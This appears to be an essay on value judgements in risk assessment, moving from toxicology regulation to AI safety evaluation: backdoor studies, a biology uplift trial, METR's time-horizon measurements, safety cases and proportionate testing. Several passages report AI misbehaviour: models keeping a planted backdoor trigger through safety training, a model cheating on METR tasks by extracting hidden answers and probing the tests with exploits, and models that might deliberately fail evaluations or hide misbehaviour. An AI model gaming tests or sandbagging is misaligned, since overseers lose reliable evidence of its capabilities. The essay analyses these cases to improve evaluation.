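Even Douglas accepts that what people want to be true does not affect how strongly a set of rat tumours supports a claim about a solvent. In that sense, people can separate facts from values in principle. But somebody must first choose which question to answer and what to measure, as with the coal mines. A clean division of work would therefore need value judgements before the science as well as after it.

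In practice, scientists can separate facts from values only to a degree. A good test is whether competent teams, working independently and with different values, produce estimates close enough to lead to the same decision. Engineers weighing the same steel beam would pass this test, but the pathologists who read the dioxin slides and the agencies that assessed glyphosate would not. In such cases, an official who receives only the final estimate is relying on judgements she hasn't been told about.

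Sikorski argues that separating facts from values can be a valid ideal even if nobody fully achieves it, and suggests hedging as one way to pursue it. Ward and Creel reject Betz's defence of the value-free ideal, but they still want scientists to hedge when a plain claim would rest on standards that many people do not share, because they think a government should be able to justify its rules to the people it coerces.

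However, getting closer to an ideal is not always an improvement. Suppose an assessment contains ten value judgements, and the assessors remove the six most obvious. If they then call the result purely scientific, readers may be worse off than with all ten visible, because they will stop looking for the other four. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, calls the official separation of assessment from management a façade, and adds that a reasonable alternative analysis is nearly always possible. An agency that claims to have followed only the science will struggle to explain why it chose one reasonable analysis over another.

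The rule seems worth keeping for the estimate itself, as long as agencies publish their defaults and officials take responsibility for them. An agency could then admit that it deliberately chose a cautious model, but it would still be wrong to distort the data. Outsiders would know which parts of the assessment to challenge on moral grounds and which on scientific grounds.

### Current rules in the United States and the European Union

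The EU has gone further than the Red Book's committee advised by giving the two tasks to different institutions. Under the EU's general food law of 2002, EFSA assesses risks, while the European Commission and the member states manage them. The law requires assessment to be independent and objective. Managers may consider "other legitimate factors" in addition to the assessment, and take precautions when the science is uncertain.

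EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty resembles Betz's advice. It asks assessors to say how uncertain they are, with probabilities where possible, and leaves decision-makers to judge how much certainty they need. Its standard scale has nine bands, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", but experts may give their own range, which meets part of Steele's objection. EFSA has also warned its experts that words such as "negligible" can suggest a judgement about what is acceptable.

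The international food standards body, Codex Alimentarius, deals more directly with default assumptions. Its principles call for risk managers to set the policy on these assumptions before an assessment starts, in consultation with the assessors. This gives the value judgement to the people with authority to make it, although they can only settle the choices that someone has identified beforehand.

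In the United States, the EPA has described the Red Book's principles as part of its practice since 1983. In 1995 its administrator told staff to identify policy choices within risk assessments and to involve policymakers in making them. The agency's 2005 cancer guidelines direct assessors to analyse the available data first and use a default only where a gap remains. According to ITRC, many agencies that oversee the clean-up of polluted sites still start with defaults.

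The EPA's 2005 guidelines also set a policy that default assumptions should protect health. By contrast, an executive order of May 2025 directs federal agencies not to rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. Neither instruction is a finding about rats or people, but the choice between them could change the cancer risk an assessor calculates for the town's water.

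## How evidence about the safety of AI systems is judged

Toxicologists argue about their default assumptions, but they have standard tests and decades of past assessments to draw on. People who assess AI systems have much less. They often have to decide what the results mean while they are still working out how to test the system, and many of them work for the company that wants to release it.

### Values in alignment research

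Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Dung argues that the experimental part of this field is "strongly" value-laden. He thinks a field is strongly value-laden if its findings are very uncertain, those findings directly affect important social decisions, and its central claims are mixed claims, which have a value judgement built into a definition.

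Evidence about AI safety is uncertain partly because the field is young and researchers have not yet agreed on its methods or concepts. In 2024, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in a prompt, and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Such training may also fail on a model that became deceptive by itself, or the result may be specific to how the researchers planted the behaviour. The answer matters to society because companies use findings like this when they decide which systems to release.

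To show that alignment claims are mixed, Dung discusses a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers the raters like. A 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, reported that developers could combine this method with training in skills such as coding "without any degradation in alignment". The researchers let the raters decide what was helpful and harmless. Dung points out that long, nuanced answers may be more helpful than hurried raters think. Someone who believes this would consider the same model less well aligned.

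Deciding which of two AI systems is better aligned requires a value judgement when each does better on a different measure. Suppose one version of a chatbot answers 2 of 100 dangerous requests and refuses 20 of 100 innocent ones, while another answers 5 of the dangerous requests and refuses 5 of the innocent ones. Anyone can check these counts, but which version is better aligned depends on whether 3 more dangerous answers are worse than 15 more needless refusals.

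One reply is that this confuses technical alignment, which concerns only whether a system meets a stated goal, with ethics, which concerns what the goal should be. On this view, Bai's team reached a conditional finding of the kind Betz recommends, that the method works if the raters' preferences are the goal. Dung answers that researchers rarely present their findings this way. None of the abstracts of the experimental studies he discusses identifies an ethical assumption or makes its conclusions conditional on one. Bai's team did say that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would help to settle how an AI should behave, but it considered the raters' judgements sufficient for studying technical alignment and did not return to the question.

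Dung's answer describes how researchers currently write, and Dung admits that only a full review of the literature could confirm it. It does not show that alignment findings have to be mixed claims. Hubinger's team specified the bad behaviour in advance, so whether training removed it is as factual as a tumour count, unlike whether a chatbot is "harmless". But the reply does not address the other two parts of Dung's argument. A researcher who asks only whether a system meets a stated goal still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and people may still get hurt if she is wrong.

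### Which harms count

Researchers also disagree about what "AI safety" covers. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that it should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They object to reserving the term for possible catastrophes from future systems, because they think people should judge each effort on its merits. But a broad definition could lead to "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the way words about harm come to cover milder and milder cases. If "unsafe" describes both a rude chatbot and one that helps to build a biological weapon, a company can advertise progress on rudeness as progress on safety.

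Assessors can avoid some of this confusion by naming the harm they tested for, but they still have to decide how severe it must be to count. Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential proposal that counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with the wrong goal is a hazard only when the damage reaches that scale, and who decides. A developer who adopted this threshold could truthfully report no hazards for a chatbot that worsened thousands of people's delusions without killing anyone.

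### A laboratory trial with two readings

Nearly everyone agrees that helping people make biological weapons counts as a harm. By early 2025 there was some reason to think that AI models could give such help. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. But nobody knew whether a model that could answer such questions would be much use to a beginner in a laboratory.

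For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

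The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore found no statistically significant uplift, or increase in what novices could do (p = 0.76).

However, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that, by the researchers' later estimate, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, that range is compatible with anything from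 under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent succeeding with it.

Most of the other results slightly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis and turned to it because completion rates were so low, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, although alternative models gave broadly similar estimates.

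The trial therefore supports both "no significant uplift" and "substantial uplift not excluded". The first phrase suits someone who thinks critics must show that the models are dangerous, and the second someone who thinks developers must show that they are safe. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the group that ran the trial, takes a middle position, reporting "some confidence there was not a large effect" and signs of modest help.

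The published figures imply roughly a 13 per cent chance that AI at least doubles success on a typical task, assuming the estimate follows a lognormal curve. Two evaluators who agree about what happened in the laboratory can still reach different conclusions using the threshold formula. One who thinks that missing such an effect is nine times as bad as a false alarm should treat the models as dangerous if the chance is above 10 per cent, so she would do so here. One who thinks it only four times as bad should wait until the chance is above 20 per cent.

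They might also disagree about whether doubling is the right effect to worry about. In a survey that accompanied the trial, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift (Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 2025 trial's interval for a typical task excludes a fivefold effect. This is reassuring about mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours' training, but newer models or more skilled users could do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, since the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

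### Three measurements of one model

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it hid exploits in its interim submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

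The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The best way to count cheating depends on what the count is for, as with deaths per ton of coal and deaths per miner. An employer who wants a working program has good reason to count cheating as failure, because a program that merely copies the expected answer is no use to him. Someone who fears that a model will defeat the controls around it has some reason to count cheating as success, because finding and exploiting hidden flaws is the ability she is worried about. Excluding the cheating attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that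 reveal most about a capable model. That helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR may well be right, since a sudden leap in ability would probably have affected the other scores too. But a trend is poor evidence that a particular model follows it, and assessors most need to detect models that depart from it.

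METR also found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved openly and OpenAI reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. This is reasonable, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because passing a test is not evidence of safety if a deceptive model would pass as often as a safe one.

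### Ruling danger out or showing that it exists

AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they will apply when a model reaches them. Since the evidence is often unclear, the decision to apply safeguards depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose assessors think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model could help a novice to make a biological weapon. The developer would apply safeguards if its policy is to do so unless it can rule out this capability, but not if it waits for proof that the model has crossed the threshold.

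In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI chose the more cautious rule for handling uncertain evidence about biological weapons risk. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its safety standards, although it had not determined that the model had reached the capability that requires that level. It said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web, as having "High" capability in biology. It called this decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm.

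The threshold formula supports such a rule when a false alarm does little harm. Both companies still released their products, and the main drawbacks were tighter security and filters that sometimes block innocent questions from biologists. If a designation prevented a release, a false alarm would harm the company much more, and the company would have a motive to demand stronger proof of danger. A developer that readily adds safeguards may therefore be much slower to withhold a model.

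Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to rule out a danger. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the company could no longer use them to show it was below the next threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of the staff, up to about 17 per cent of their colleagues might have disagreed. They were also assessing their employer's product. Anthropic compensated for the weak evidence by writing the sabotage risk report that would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold.

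METR used a different standard for its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. It asked what was most likely given all the evidence, not whether it could rule out the alternative. Under the rule Anthropic used for biological weapons in 2025, estimates ranging from 11 to over 270 hours might have justified the opposite verdict.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Several AI developers and researchers have proposed using safety cases like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues against making safety cases the main thing that companies publish. He expects researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe to become worse at noticing that it isn't. He also doubts that a company would stop if it could not make a good case, so its staff would be under pressure to produce a bad one.

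He prefers risk reports, which would set out the strongest evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and any risks the company could not rule out. It would not have to state how large the risk was, as long as it gave readers the information to estimate it.

Greenblatt considers the objection that this gives up too much, because a developer that cannot show its model is safe should not go ahead. Evidence will often be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. Scarce evidence will favour release if critics have to prove danger, and a pause if developers have to prove safety. He agrees that developers should have the burden of proof, but predicts that "you have not shown this is safe" will rarely be enough to make anyone act. The *Challenger* engineers had a similar problem the night before the launch, when they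 had doubts about the cold but no proof that it was dangerous.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is really criticising bad safety cases. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases at the end of development, to argue that a finished model is safe because tests did not reveal dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI companies begin the safety case when development begins. It would then contain much of the evidence that Greenblatt wants in a risk report, including decisions about training data and methods.

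This answers his point about evidence better than his point about motives. The Nimrod's safety case failed even with an independent adviser, and an AI company under commercial pressure could easily repeat its faults. The company could also write a misleading risk report, as Greenblatt concedes, but an author asked to present evidence on both sides has less excuse for leaving out unfavourable evidence.

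Greenblatt suggests that a risk report could include a safety case for reviewers to criticise. Anthropic has since moved towards his format. The third version of its safety policy, introduced in 2026, provides for regular risk reports. The company writes these itself, whereas Greenblatt would ideally have outsiders embedded in the company write them.

Extreme risks are a problem for either document. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would appear infinite. They suggest that the British principle of making risk as low as reasonably practicable would help, because it lets a developer stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the harm were infinite, no finite cost could be disproportionate to it, and the developer could never stop. To apply the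 principle, somebody has to give extinction a finite value, and the engineering literature does not provide one.

### As safe as the previous model

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing a new model with an older one. In late 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, to be a "low-risk incremental improvement". It had concluded that small advances on the earlier GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was investigating. It estimated the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no changes to its design or training that seemed critical for risk.

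This was a reasonable argument because METR had assessed the earlier model and checked what had changed. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many AI systems are compared with people or software that nobody certified as safe. Matching such a baseline shows only that the new system is no worse, and the baseline may already be unacceptable.

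In a case study by Lee and colleagues, a government tested an AI model as a replacement for one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. In 200 invented cases, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for pairs of one human and the AI. The study concluded that the new process was at least as reliable on this measure, but consistency does not show that the scores are accurate, since two reviewers who share a prejudice will agree with each other. Lee and colleagues also set the limit for inconsistency at 5 per cent, so they would have accepted a process that was two-thirds more inconsistent than the human one.

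Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6 (1.1 to the power of 10), even though every comparison found the new model acceptable. Comparing each model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor would prevent this, but the developer would then have to justify the limit.

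### Developers as judges of their own evidence

Companies that build AI systems also choose many of the tests, run them and decide whether the results are good enough. Dung fears "alignment washing", in which a company does safety research to improve its image but avoids work that might hurt its profits. He compares this to the tobacco industry's selective funding of research. He does not want companies to stop doing safety research, because they might spend the money on more powerful systems instead. He recommends more public funding, and panels of citizens to examine the field's value judgements.

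Outside testers help, but they often depend on the company for access. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Even readers who trust METR completely may therefore wonder whether OpenAI would have let it publish a damning report.

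Redwood Research proposes that publicly named reviewers without financial ties read the unredacted report and comment on what the company removed. Greenblatt is not sure that such reviewers would be much better than the staff of companies with strong safety teams, but he thinks it would be easier to criticise a company for shutting out a named group than for how it chooses its own staff.

The laboratory trial shows that careful design can limit a funder's influence. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The funders advised on some aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI. These precautions made it hard for anyone to shape the result to suit the industry, but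 people could still choose the more convenient of its two interpretations.

### Stricter norms or proportionate tests

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the field should demand much stronger evidence than other AI research does. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1 per cent could include a catastrophe. He therefore wants people to examine every safety claim as though it were false, and to require more evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. One of the eight principles in his proposed code calls for independent verification. The code would make it easier for outsiders to check researchers' claims, but would not certify any system as safe.

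To support his case that the field needs such a code, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. He infers that independent verification cannot be common, since the 95 per cent interval for the true proportion of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. The sample is very small, and only Navaie coded it. It is also hard for a new paper to cite a replication of its own findings, so his measure would miss any later checks. He calls the result a pilot and is working on a study of at least 30 papers.

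Since August 2025, EU law has required the developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate serious risks, and the European Commission's AI Office held workshops on how much testing it could fairly demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that, under the EU's principle of proportionality, a required test must be suitable, meaning it provides useful information about the risk; necessary, meaning no equally effective test is less burdensome; and balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

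A regulator assessing the danger that criminals will use AI to find flaws in software could start with the cheapest of three available tests, which shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against real targets, so the regulator could stop there. If the model succeeds, the regulator could demand one of the more realistic and expensive tests.

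Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a cheap test flags 9 of them along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones. If developers ran a more expensive test only on the flagged models, they would test 27 models instead of 100 but miss one dangerous model. Whether avoiding 73 expensive tests justifies missing that model depends on how much harm it could do.

Navaie regards a missed hazard as the worse error, and accepts that his rules will delay or discredit some true claims. Mougan and colleagues do not rank the two errors in general. Their test is designed to prevent an excessive burden on developers, but they also warn against too little protection. They say the EU's precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing the tests until evaluators are confident enough, and accept that choosing the balance requires a value judgement.

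The two proposals agree that greater risks justify more testing, but they conflict most when a model might be deceptive. Starting with a cheap test makes sense if a model that fails it lacks the ability. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide dangerous behaviour during an evaluation, and a model that deliberately failed the cheap test would never be given the expensive one. Evaluators could reduce this danger by giving the expensive test to a random sample of the models that fail the cheap one. If they sampled one in ten, developers in the example would run about seven additional expensive tests, but the dangerous model that the cheap test missed would still have a 90 per cent chance of not being given the expensive one.
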